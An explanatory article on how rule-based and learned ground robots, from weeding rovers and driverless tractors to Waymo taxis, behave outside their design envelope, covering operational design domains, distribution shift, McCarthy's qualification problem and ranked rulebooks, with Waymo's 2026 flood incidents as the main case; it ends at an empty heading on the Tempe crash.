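# How rule-based and learned ground robots behave outside the conditions they were designed for

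## How ground robots decide what to do

A ground robot is a machine that travels over land and chooses at least part of its own movement. Driverless taxis are the best-known kind. Waymo's taxis had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Other ground robots include driverless tractors and quarry trucks, delivery robots, four-legged inspection robots and some military vehicles. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 Quint Pottinger, a Kentucky farmer, became the first in the United States to plant an entire crop with a driverless tractor. At about six in the morning, Pottinger checked the cameras and started the tractor, which planted corn until around midnight.

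Nobody steers these robots from moment to moment, so their safety depends on how software turns sensor readings into movement. Engineers write some of that software as explicit rules and train the rest on data. The two kinds tend to fail in different ways when the robot encounters something new.

### A branch in the rapeseed

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors record the surroundings. Perception software turns the recordings into concepts, such as "person" or "row of plants". Planning software predicts what could happen next and chooses a course of action, and low-level controllers carry it out through the motors and brakes.

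Grillon, a French weeding rover, is a useful example of the chain because *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (Biardeau, Capelle-Laizé and colleagues, 2026) reports its reaction times. The rover weighs about two tons, works a strip three metres wide and drives itself through crops at up to 1.2 metres per second, roughly walking pace. Suppose a branch has fallen across its path and lies partly under the leaves.

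The rover's main safety sensor is a lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. It sits 80 cm above the ground because a lower beam would constantly hit the crop and stop the machine. The branch is below the beam, so the lidar does not detect it. A colour camera can record the branch if part of it shows between the plants, but a single image does not directly measure distance. Deere, the American tractor maker, gets distance by comparing overlapping views from several cameras. Many road vehicles add radar, which measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust.

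Other sensors tell the robot where it is. Wheel sensors count rotations, and software combines the count with motion-sensor readings to estimate how far and in which direction the robot has moved. Satellite positioning gives the robot's location on a map, which wheel counts cannot. Deere's first autonomous tractor continuously checked its position against a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map, with an accuracy of under an inch, according to SAE International's *Deere advances in-field autonomy*. Trees can block the satellite signal, so Deere added lidar to its orchard tractor, according to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines* (2025). In simulations for *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (2026), a tractor kept navigating through a 20-second loss of satellite signal by using lidar to track the crop rows.

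The robot must next interpret the camera image, which to the computer is a grid of numbers. Biardeau and colleagues trained a neural network on 5,400 obstacle-free images of rapeseed to reconstruct the visual features of a normal field from the current image and a short memory of the preceding ones. The network reconstructs a branch badly, and the size of the mismatch serves as an alarm score, so nobody has to list branches as a hazard beforehand. On rapeseed, the faster version of the network scored 0.950 on a scale where 1 means that every image with an obstacle gets a higher alarm score than every clear one and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.823 on corn, which the training images did not include.

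A robot can simply stop when the alarm score passes a threshold. Steering around the branch is harder because the software must also judge whether the ground beside it is clear. Deere's tillage tractor stops and leaves that judgement to the farmer, who can remotely tell it to go around, according to AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025).

Then the rover has to act, and by now it has moved. The faster network needs only 14 milliseconds per image, but capturing the image takes 100 milliseconds and passing data between components takes more. Biardeau and colleagues put the total reaction time at 291 milliseconds. The stopping distance *d* is approximately

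*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is speed, *t* is reaction time and *a* is the deceleration under braking. At full speed the rover covers about 35 cm before the brakes engage and another 22 cm while braking, 57 cm in all. The squared term explains why faster machines need to detect obstacles from much further off. Deere extended the range of its cameras from 16 to 24 metres in the second generation of its system, and its machines could then drive 40% faster.

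### Rules written in advance

A rule-based controller is software that responds to situations in ways people specified in advance. The simplest has a single rule. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) gives the example of a tractor whose front lidar tripped a relay in the safety circuit when it detected an obstacle. Such a rule works without identifying the obstacle, but the sensor has to detect it, and in an orchard the sensor may miss a person half hidden by trees, posts or bins.

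Developers often combine rules into a state machine. This is a list of modes, such as following a row, waiting or reversing, with a written condition for every switch between them. A behaviour tree does a similar job using a branching checklist that the software runs through repeatedly. Nav2, an open-source navigation framework for ground robots that mostly work indoors, uses behaviour trees.

Rules can also score terrain by how difficult or risky it is to cross. A team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built a navigation system that did this for a competition in which robots explored mines and a power plant without satellite positioning. *Autonomous Off-road Navigation over Extreme Terrains with Perceptually-challenging Conditions* (Thakker, Alatur and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system estimated traversability, meaning whether a given vehicle can cross a patch of ground, and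 with how much difficulty or risk. The software placed a virtual model of the robot on the measured surface. If the slope exceeded a threshold, the robot might tip over. If too many measured points fell inside the robot's body, it would hit something. If a hollow was hidden from view and too few ground points surrounded it, the software marked the place as impassable as a precaution.

A planner then looks for the cheapest route across the resulting map. In its simplest form it picks the path that minimises

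*J* = Σ (*length* + *w* × *risk*)

summed over the patches of ground that the path crosses. The engineers choose the weight *w*. With a high value the robot makes long detours around doubtful ground, and with a low value it takes the short way and accepts more slips. The planner may find a route that no engineer thought of, but it ranks routes only by the costs that someone wrote down.

Thakker and colleagues also wrote rules for recovering when the planner failed. The robot could wipe its map and start again, retrace its path, head for the most open space, or follow a wall. In one round of the competition, the wheeled robots needed 6.9 of these recoveries per kilometre and the four-legged robots needed 13.

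### Policies learned from data

A learned policy is a function that maps sensor readings to actions. Engineers choose its general form, usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers or more, and training sets those numbers. The policy computes an action *a* = *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*o*), where *o* is the sensor readings and *θ* is the adjustable numbers.

In imitation learning, the training data are demonstrations, which are recordings of human drivers' surroundings and actions. Training adjusts *θ* to make the average difference between the policy's actions and the drivers' as small as possible. This does not require a theory of good driving, but it also gives the policy no direct information about situations the drivers never got into.

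Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrations with trial and error. The policy acts, a scoring function gives a reward or a penalty, and training adjusts *θ* to raise the total reward. Most of this training happens in simulation, where crashes do no damage and a computer can run many trials at once. People still write rules indirectly, since they usually specify the rewards and build the simulator. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human driving, and it now trains with reinforcement learning in simulation and on the records of its own driverless trips, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

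A newer kind of policy, the vision-language-action model, starts from a large model that has already learned from images and text. Developers extend it to take a camera image and an instruction in ordinary language and produce an action. Such a model is attractive for its general knowledge, since it may have learned something about fallen branches without ever having driven near one. Waymo uses a related vision-language model to advise its driving software, but not to control the car. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the car has room to pass, but the model can signal that it should take another route. Waymo finds these models too slow for real-time control, so a faster network handles the immediate driving.

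### Mixtures

Few working ground robots are purely rule-based or purely learned. They commonly combine learned perception with written decision rules, as Deere's autonomous tractor does. A neural network sorts the pixels of each camera image into classes such as ground, sky and tree, in about a tenth of a second. A written rule then stops the tractor if something unidentified is in the way. The system worked as intended, but Deere had not expected so many birds, and the tractor kept stopping for them, according to DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (2023). Vision Systems Design reports that at night even a moth in the lights could stop the 40,000-pound machine. To fix the bird problem, Deere trained the network on a new class of object, "floaters", and added a rule that the tractor should keep going when it detects one.

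Waymo does roughly the reverse. A learned model proposes the car's path, and a separate layer checks each proposal against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. The checking layer also uses machine learning, so the system does not divide neatly into a learned part and a part with written rules. *The Unified Autonomy Stack* (Dharmadhikari, Khedekar and colleagues, 2026) combines even more methods in software for flying and legged robots. A planner searches for routes on a map, a policy trained by reinforcement learning steers around obstacles that the map missed, and a final mathematical check can override commands that would lead to a collision.

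Developers disagree about how much of this structure they need. Some of Waymo's competitors rely increasingly on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single network turns camera images into steering commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, argued that this adds risk because even the best models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but engineers can inspect a written limit on its own more easily than they can a single learned behavior in a large network.

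### The closed loop

Whatever the mixture, the robot runs through the four stages many times a second, and each action changes what its sensors record next. Engineers call this a closed loop, and it usually helps the robot correct its errors. If the rover drifts ten centimetres to the left, the next image shows the crop row off centre and the controller steers back.

The correction works only while the software measures the drift properly. If the wheels slip in mud and the rotation count overstates the distance travelled by 2%, the position estimate is two metres out after 100 metres. A controller that uses this estimate will turn two metres too early, and every later move will start from the wrong place. A satellite fix would remove the error, if the rover can get one. Learned policies have a related weakness. A small steering mistake can lead to views that the demonstrations never contained,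 where the next mistake is likely to be larger.

The loop also makes controllers hard to test on recordings. When engineers replay a recorded drive, the other cars move as they did originally, even if the software under test brakes or swerves. Waymo therefore tests in simulations where the surrounding traffic reacts.

### Unstructured ground

How often a robot meets something new depends a good deal on where it works. Unstructured ground lacks lanes, surfaces, markings or conventions that a robot can rely on, though this is a matter of degree. A warehouse is highly structured because the floor is flat, the shelves stay where the map has them, and the owner decides who comes in. A city street is less structured because, although it has lanes, signals and traffic law, anyone may use it and some people break the rules.

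A flood can make a mapped street undrivable in minutes. On the morning of November 18, 2026, a storm flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco, and water spouted from the manholes. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that were still passable (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). The lane was still on the map, but the map no longer showed where a car could drive. Several other Waymo cars got stuck in the same storm, and the company suspended its service in the city (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, it withdrew its cars from the whole Bay Area before the next storm arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

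A farm field may be more orderly than that street, even without lane markings. The crop stands in rows, the farmer has mapped the boundary, and few strangers walk through. But the surface is not dependable, and leaves hide what lies under them. A forest has even less structure. Thakker and colleagues note that the boundary between ground and obstacle is vague on rough terrain, and they defined ground as whatever the particular robot can drive on. By that definition, a log may be an obstacle to a wheeled robot and ground to a legged one, so the degree of structure depends partly on the robot.

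How much harm a mistake does also depends on where the robot is. A tractor that halts for a moth in an empty field wastes some of the farmer's time. A car that halts on a flooded street can hold up everyone behind it, and a two-ton rover that fails to halt may hit whatever is under the leaves, which could be a person. Engineers can plan for each of these cases once they have thought of it. It is harder to know what a robot will do in a situation that its designers did not foresee and that falls outside its design envelope, the full set of conditions for which people designed and checked its safe behaviour.

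## What counts as outside the design envelope

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but kept going. Waymo described this in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a notice to the US road-safety regulator. The water swept the car into a creek, according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026).

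The car had surely left its design envelope, but it is hard to say in what sense. It was apparently driving in conditions that Waymo had approved, and its software had recognised the hazard. Engineers describe such cases as "outside the operating conditions" or "out of distribution", sometimes using the two phrases interchangeably. There are at least four boundaries, and a robot can cross one while staying well inside the others.

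### Four boundaries

A design envelope covers the condition of the machine as well as its surroundings. If engineers tested a tractor's safety only with clean cameras and working brakes, a tractor with mud on its lens is outside the envelope, even on a dry day in its usual field.

Developers write down part of the envelope as the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which they intend the system to work. A driverless taxi's ODD might name a city, a set of streets and a limit on rainfall. The developer chooses the ODD, so they can change it without changing how the robot drives.

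The coverage of the training data is a separate boundary, which depends on what the recordings and simulations contained. Developers can examine it, although they may struggle to describe millions of images in a useful way. The vehicle's physical limits are another boundary, because a car loses its grip or floats in deep enough water however good its software is.

Finally, a robot's competence is the range of situations in which the whole system actually behaves safely. This range matters most, but it is not documented anywhere, so developers estimate it from tests and experience and try to set the operational design domain (ODD) inside it. If they make the ODD too narrow, the robot goes unused in conditions it could handle, and if they make it too wide, the robot may operate where it is unsafe.

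### Writing the boundary down

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, a standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (level 0) to full (level 5). Under J3016, an ODD can include limits on weather, geography and time of day, and can require certain kinds of road or traffic to be present or absent. A level 4 vehicle, such as a Waymo taxi, drives itself only within its ODD. A level 5 vehicle would have to cope with any road conditions that a human driver could manage, and no ground robot has reached that level.

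J3016 does not specify how to write the conditions down. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, provides a common vocabulary for roads. It groups conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environment (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other vehicles and pedestrians). ASAM OpenODD, a machine-readable format from a car-industry standards body, uses similar categories.

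Developers using OpenODD must also decide how to treat conditions they don't list. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenODD's two modes. The ODD excludes unlisted conditions in restrictive mode and includes them in permissive mode.

One of their examples is a seeding machine limited to loamy soil, daylight, precise satellite positioning and slopes of at most 5 degrees. If a storm leaves a pool of water in the field, the field is outside a restrictive ODD but inside a permissive one, because the list does not mention water. The restrictive ODD is more cautious, but a person or a component still has to notice the pool before the machine will stop, and developers are unlikely to have built a detector for a condition they never thought to list.

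### Why farms resist listing

Driving on a farm, unlike driving on a road, is part of another job, such as sowing or spraying, which sets its own limits on speed, route and timing. Felske and colleagues, who work at the farm-machinery maker Claas and two German universities, concluded that none of the standards they reviewed fully met agriculture's needs.

Part of the difficulty on farms is that soil, crop type, growth stage and natural obstacles differ from field to field. The machines differ too. A towed sprayer can be more than 48 metres wide, so it needs a much wider clear path than a car does. Farms are easier in one respect, because the machines typically work at 20 km/h or less and can stop within a short distance.

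A fixed list of operating conditions can become inaccurate because the robot's own work changes its surroundings. A combine harvester turns standing wheat into stubble as it goes and raises dust that can blind its cameras, so a list that was accurate at seven in the morning may be wrong by noon.

Felske and colleagues propose an agricultural ODD, or Ag-ODD, that adds the work process to the description. It uses condition-dependent variables, which each have a starting value, a trigger and an end value. For example, a patch of ground could start as "standing crop" and become "stubble" once the harvester has passed over it. Developers can then state which machines may enter the patch in each condition.

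Felske and colleagues pair the Ag-ODD with a method for generating test scenarios. PEGASUS, an earlier German project for road vehicles, described scenarios in six layers: the road layout, the infrastructure, temporary changes, moving objects, the environment and digital information. Felske and colleagues add a seventh layer for the farm process. Developers derive a first Ag-ODD from the intended use, the machine's abilities and a hazard analysis. They then derive scenarios from the layers and check them for mismatches with the Ag-ODD. If a scenario includes a condition that the Ag-ODD does not clearly include or exclude, they revise the Ag-ODD and repeat the process until no more changes are needed.

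This procedure looks sensible and should catch many omissions. But it has been demonstrated on constructed examples, so there is no evidence yet on how it performs with a working machine. And because it compares one description with another, if the developers forgot flooded furrows in both, the loop will converge with the furrows still missing.

EMESRT, an international group that sets requirements for mining equipment, treats the limits of collision-avoidance systems as specific to each site and changeable. It illustrates them with storyboards of dangerous situations, such as a blind approach or a pedestrian entering a work area. A NATO standard for vehicle mobility replaces the yes-or-no list with probabilities. It combines a model of the vehicle with maps of slope, soil strength and moisture to estimate how likely the vehicle is to get across, and it records whether each terrain value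 was measured, inferred or assumed. This seems a more accurate way to describe a muddy hillside than a line on a map, but it mainly addresses the vehicle's physical limits, and cameras may still work poorly on a slope that the wheels can climb.

### Regions inside regions

Even a complete ODD would not tell developers where a learned component works. Hodge and colleagues show why with a diagram of nested regions:

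- *W* is everything that the system could possibly encounter.
- *C* is the ODD.
- *M* is the part of the ODD that the trained model covers.
- *B* is a set of gaps within *M*, where the model makes errors anyway.

In symbols, *B* ⊂ *M* ⊂ *C* ⊂ *W*. The model should work in the part of *M* outside *B*, but the rest of the operational design domain (ODD) is a problem.

Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for a car sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is in *W* but outside *C*, because nobody intended the car to drive in China. A rare European sign may be in *C* but outside *M*, because the training images contained too few examples. Another European sign may fall into *B* because, although the training images included it, the engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and the resulting model never learned that sign.

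An observer would see the car miss a sign in each case, but the remedies differ. Keeping the car in Europe avoids the Chinese sign, more images may let it recognize the rare one, and a gap in *B* calls for a different model or different training.

The nesting is a simplification. A detector trained on pictures from many countries might read some Chinese signs correctly, so part of what a model can do may lie outside the ODD. The diagram also describes only data and models, not the limits of the tyres and brakes, so a car can be well inside *M*, with every object correctly identified, and still slide off an icy bend.

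Gaps also occur in common situations. Waymo's cars drove past school buses with flashing stop lights, an ordinary sight on American streets. Waymo recalled the software and reported completing an update in November 2025. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that US regulators are now reviewing whether the update worked, because most of the incidents appear to have happened after it.

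### When the data shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers trained a model on and the data that it meets in use. Let *x* be an input, such as a camera image, and let *y* be the correct answer, such as "person" or "no person". The training data follow some joint probability distribution, which can be written in two ways:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) *p*(*x* | *y*)

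Here *p*(*x*) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and *p*(*y* | *x*) describes how likely each answer is for a given input. The standard kinds of shift are changes in different factors.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), while the right answer for any given input, *p*(*y* | *x*), stays the same. A standard example is a detector trained on daytime images and used at night. The weeding rover's move from rapeseed to corn is roughly another, since a branch is an obstacle in either crop. The shift can also come from the machine itself, and Hodge and colleagues mention blurred cameras, sensor mountings that loosen and vibrate, and a program written for Celsius that receives Fahrenheit.

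**Label shift** is a change in *p*(*y*) while *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same, as when people appear in more images but look the same as before. Suppose an orchard robot's camera records a vague upright shape, which appears in 20% of images with a person and 1% of images without one. If the training images came from quiet weeks, when 1 image in 1,000 contained a person, the chance that the shape is a person is about 2%. During the harvest, when 1 image in 20 might contain a person, the chance rises to about 51%. A detector still calibrated to the quiet weeks would mistake too many people for posts.

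Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a more drastic change, the arrival of a new class. Adjusting the odds does not help, because the network has no category for the new class. Developers have to add one, as Deere did for birds.

**Concept shift** is a change in *p*(*y* | *x*), which means the same input can now have a different right answer. A patch of clay that bore a tractor's weight last week may not bear it after a night of rain, even if the surface has dried and the camera image is nearly identical. Mechanical wear can also cause concept shift in a model that predicts how the vehicle responds to commands. The weeding rover needs about 22 cm to brake from full speed. If worn brakes halved its deceleration, it would need about 44 cm, but a model fitted before the wear would still predict 22 cm.

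The boundary between covariate and concept shift depends partly on the sensors. If the tractor had a soil moisture probe, wet clay would produce new input values, and the shift would be a covariate shift. Without the probe, the moisture is hidden and the shift is a concept shift, because the correct output for the same image has changed. The distinction matters in practice because a monitor that looks for unusual images may detect a covariate shift but is very unlikely to detect a change that leaves the images as they were.

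### Competence without a shift

All of these definitions compare whole collections of data. They are useful for predicting how a model's average error will change in a new city or on a new crop. But a robot meets one situation at a time, so in practice what matters is whether its model can handle that situation.

In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) separate distribution shift from what they call functional uncertainty. Functional uncertainty concerns a particular model's domain of competence, meaning when and where people can trust its individual predictions. Two networks trained on the same images can have different domains of competence, even though the data have shifted equally for both. Sinha and colleagues also observe that researchers have no agreed definition of "out-of-distribution" (OOD). The term most often describes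 an input that is unlike the training data, and it is best understood that way, without implying that the robot will fail.

A model can fail with no shift at all. Suppose that a certain situation, perhaps a horse loose on a city street, occurs once in every 100,000 trips, and that the training data contain 50,000 trips from exactly the same streets and seasons as the later service. If *q* is the chance per trip and *N* the number of trips, the chance that the data contain no example is

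(1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−*qN*</sup> = *e*<sup>−0.5</sup> ≈ 61%

A fleet that then makes a million trips should meet about ten such horses. Each encounter is a rare event inside the ODD, since the street is on the map, the weather is fine, and the traffic statistics match those in training. The model may still not have learned how to respond.

An input can also be unfamiliar without making the robot unsafe. A cyclist in a dinosaur costume may be unlike anything in a taxi's training data, but the car will be safe as long as it gives the cyclist enough room. Mistaking the cyclist for a pedestrian would count as an error on a benchmark but might make no difference on the road. Sinha and colleagues point out that competence depends on what the rest of the system does with a prediction.

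A robot that treats every strange input as dangerous can stop unnecessarily. Traffic Technology Today reported that in early May 2026, a Waymo car stalled on North Lamar Boulevard in Austin because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane passed without difficulty. The water was probably harmless, though it may have been deeper in the car's lane.

### Known and unknown hazards

Unlike the categories so far, ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from 2022, takes account of what the developers know. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. A typical example is a camera that works to specification but cannot make out a white lorry against a bright sky.

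The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can deal with a known hazardous scenario by improving the system or excluding the scenario from the ODD. They can do neither for an unknown one until they find it, so the standard also includes a search for such scenarios through analysis, simulation and driving. Unknown harmless scenarios, such as the costumed cyclist, need no remedy, but developers cannot tell beforehand which unknown scenarios are harmless. The safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, has to show that the set of unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably small.

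Whether a hazard counts as known, however, depends on how finely people describe the scenario. A developer can list flooding as a hazard for years without knowing how its cars will behave on a particular kind of flooded road. Waymo knew about flooding in general by April 2026. Cars with passengers aboard had become stuck in floodwater in Phoenix, including during a storm the previous September, after which Waymo paused its service there for three days, according to GovTech. Another empty Waymo car had become stranded in San Antonio earlier in April, according to Texas Public Radio (2026). But Waymo may not have known about the narrower defect it described in the recall report, a tendency on "higher speed roadways" to slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable.

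### The flooded road in San Antonio

The four boundaries give different answers for the car that ended up in the creek.

The drive was probably inside the written ODD. On the day of the accident, Waymo changed the "approved scope of operation" to exclude additional conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, which it would probably not have needed to do if the scope had already excluded that drive. A day later, the same drive in the same storm would have been outside the ODD.

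It is harder to tell whether the situation was outside the training data. The perception software detected the water, so floodwater can't have been entirely new to it. The failure was in the later decision to continue. Waymo gave no cause in the recall report, and the facts are consistent with either a badly chosen threshold in a written rule or a learned planner trained on too few examples of deep water on fast roads.

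There is no such doubt that the car exceeded its physical limits and the limits of its competence. Waymo reported that all 3,791 recalled vehicles had the defect, which lay in the driving system they shared.

The car was outside its design envelope, because Waymo had not established a safe response to deep water on a fast road, yet it was apparently inside the ODD that should have described that envelope. This is worse than leaving the ODD, because a robot that crosses a written limit can at least have a rule for what to do next.

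Waymo's interim remedy changed the written limit. On April 20, Waymo restricted service according to the weather and changed the cars' maps across the whole fleet. The remedy was quick and probably prevented some accidents. It used forecasts and locations as proxies for deep water, which made cars less likely to encounter it but did not change what they would do if they reached it.

Flash flood alerts would have been a good stand-in for flooding in San Antonio, where two warnings were in effect that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. They worked badly in Atlanta a month later, on May 20, when an empty Waymo car drove onto a road flooded by storms. Waymo said the flooding began before any flash flood advisory, according to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). One passenger, a videographer for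 the newspaper, got stuck three times and spent two and a half hours on a 20-minute commute.

Waymo then halted service in five cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, or six, including Nashville, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. It also paused freeway rides across the United States while it updated its software for construction zones and flooded roads, according to S&P Global's *Waymo pauses US freeway robo-taxis to update software*. It resumed city service in late May.

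The permanent fix has taken longer. NHTSA noted in a letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the remedy was still under development, and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. On November 10, Hawkins said Waymo was still working on a fix, though that may only repeat what the company had told NHTSA in May.

Eight days later, the car stopped on Oak Street during the San Francisco storm. Stopping was safer for the car than driving on, but it is weak evidence that Waymo had fixed the defect, which concerned faster roads. According to Barmann, a passenger elsewhere in the city said one car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half as it encountered flooded streets.

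Waymo had tracked this storm in advance and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a registry of AI incidents. The car on Oak Street was blocking traffic by about 10:20 a.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 11. For at least those 40 minutes, the streets had changed but Waymo had not yet updated the conditions in which its cars were permitted to drive, so the outcome depended on how each car responded to the water in front of it.

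## Rule-based robots in conditions their rules did not foresee

A rule-based controller still acts in situations its designers did not foresee. It may apply a rule meant for something else, or do whatever the software does when no rule matches. Because the software is running as written, the robot may not register a fault.

### Four ways for a rule to fail

When no rule applies, a rule-based robot falls back on a default. A robot with rules for people, vehicles and animals may have none for an overturned trailer, but it will still do something when it reaches one, even if it only carries on as before. Designers tend to give the default less thought than the other rules because it covers cases they did not have in mind.

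A rule can also apply to a case that its author did not foresee, as when Deere's tractor stopped for birds and moths. This is more dangerous when the rule makes the robot move rather than stop.

When two rules conflict, software often follows a fixed order of priority. An order that works well in ordinary conditions can be wrong in unforeseen ones.

Finally, a sound rule can receive a wrong input. The weeding rover has a rule to stop for obstacles, but its lidar beam passes over the branch, and rewriting the rule would not make the lidar detect it.

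A single accident can involve several of these failures, but distinguishing them is still useful because a missing rule has to be written, a bad ranking has to be reordered, and a wrong input may require a better sensor.

### The qualification problem

Even careful authors can't close the gaps in their rules by listing all the exceptions, as John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, explained in *Circumscription* (1980). His example was crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. An author can keep adding conditions like these until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

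Traffic rules are also hard to write with every exception included. According to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025), drivers in Texas going either way must stop for a school bus that shows a stop sign or flashing red lights, unless the bus is on the opposite side of a divided highway. A sensible driver would probably also go on if a police officer waved them past, or if the bus had broken down and stood empty with its lights on. A programmer could add both exceptions, but would then need another rule for when the officer is waving at a different car.

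Part of the difficulty lies in logic. As McCarthy pointed out, ordinary mathematical logic is monotonic, which means that adding facts never removes a conclusion. If *q* follows from a set of facts *A*, it also follows from any larger set *B* that contains *A*:

if *A* ⊢ *q* and *A* ⊂ *B*, then *B* ⊢ *q*

Suppose a program has deduced from its rules that a boat will get everyone across a river. Telling it that the boat leaks does not undo the deduction, because the rules never mentioned leaks. People often withdraw such conclusions when they learn something new. McCarthy proposed circumscription, which lets a program conjecture that it has all the relevant facts and drop the conjecture if a new fact contradicts it. The program could carry out its plan at once or first look for facts that might change it.

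Ground robots rely on similar conjectures, usually without any formal logic behind them. A controller that follows a crop row until an obstacle appears in effect assumes that anything its sensors have not reported is absent. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's software was cautious about one kind of missing fact and marked hidden hollows as impassable. A robot that treated every unknown this way probably could not move at all, so engineers have to choose which facts are worth checking before the robot acts.

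### Ranked rules

Ranking the rules makes many explicit exceptions unnecessary. If "do not hit anyone" outranks "do not cross a double line", the rule about lines does not need to include "unless you would otherwise hit someone". Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a formal method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* and used it on driverless cars at the company nuTonomy.

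In this method, a rule is a function that takes a possible outcome *x*, including the movements of everyone nearby, and returns a number *r*(*x*) ≥ 0 for how badly that outcome breaks the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed rule might count the time spent above the limit. A collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid a crash still slows down as much as it can.

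A rulebook forbids no outcome outright, so the planner can always look for the least bad path. This is useful in unforeseen conditions, where every available path may break a rule. A robot whose rules are absolute may freeze in that situation, as some planners do in crowds.

A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of importance, which may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, wherever *x* does worse on one rule, it does better on a more important one:

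for every *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is an *r*′ > *r* with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*)

If every rule has its own rank, the robot compares outcomes by the top rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie.

An example adapted from the paper shows how a good ranking of rules can go wrong. A car comes up behind a parked car that sticks out into its lane. The moving car has three rules, in order of importance: get past the blockage, stay in the lane, and keep at least one metre from the obstacle. None of its options would cause a collision.

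| Option | Blocked? | Leaves lane? | Missing clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind | 1 | 0 | 0 m |
| Pass inside the lane, 0.4 m away | 0 | 0 | 0.6 m |
| Cross the line, 1.2 m away | 0 | 1 | 0 m |

Waiting ranks last under the first rule. The other two options tie, and passing inside the lane ranks higher under the second rule, so the vehicle never applies the clearance rule. Passing inside the lane is reasonable when the obstacle is a parked car, since a slow pass at 40 cm does no harm and keeps the vehicle out of the oncoming lane.

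Now suppose the obstacle is a person kneeling in the road to change a wheel, and the oncoming lane is empty for half a kilometre. The numbers in the table are the same, so the car passes 40 cm from the person. It would stay in its lane even if that left only 5 cm, because under this order no amount of extra clearance justifies crossing the line.

Swapping the last two rules would give the person more room, but the car would then cross the line even for a parked car that left it 99 cm instead of a metre, which would be a nuisance on a busy street. A weighted sum is more flexible. If crossing the line carries a penalty of 1 and each missing metre a penalty of 1.5, the car stays in its lane if that leaves 40 cm (a penalty of 0.9) and crosses the line if staying would leave only 5 cm (1.4 against 1). Censi and colleagues allow sums like this among rules of equal rank. But the sum still treats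 the person and the parked car alike.

A better repair is a separate rule about clearance from people, ranked above lane keeping. Somebody has to think of that rule first, and the perception software has to recognise a kneeling person. The new rule may also change choices that the old rules got right. Censi and colleagues call adding a rule "potentially destructive" in general. They proved that a new rule preserves all the existing preferences if it ranks below every other rule, but a safety rule rarely belongs there.

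The engineers also tested how the order of the rules affected the planner's choices. In one experiment, two vehicles suddenly appeared to the planner about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while its car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. Braking was limited to 3.5 m/s², so the car needed almost 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a crash. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the oncoming lane because that path left more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked above avoiding other collisions, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

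NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules at the time. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules.

### The Tempe crash

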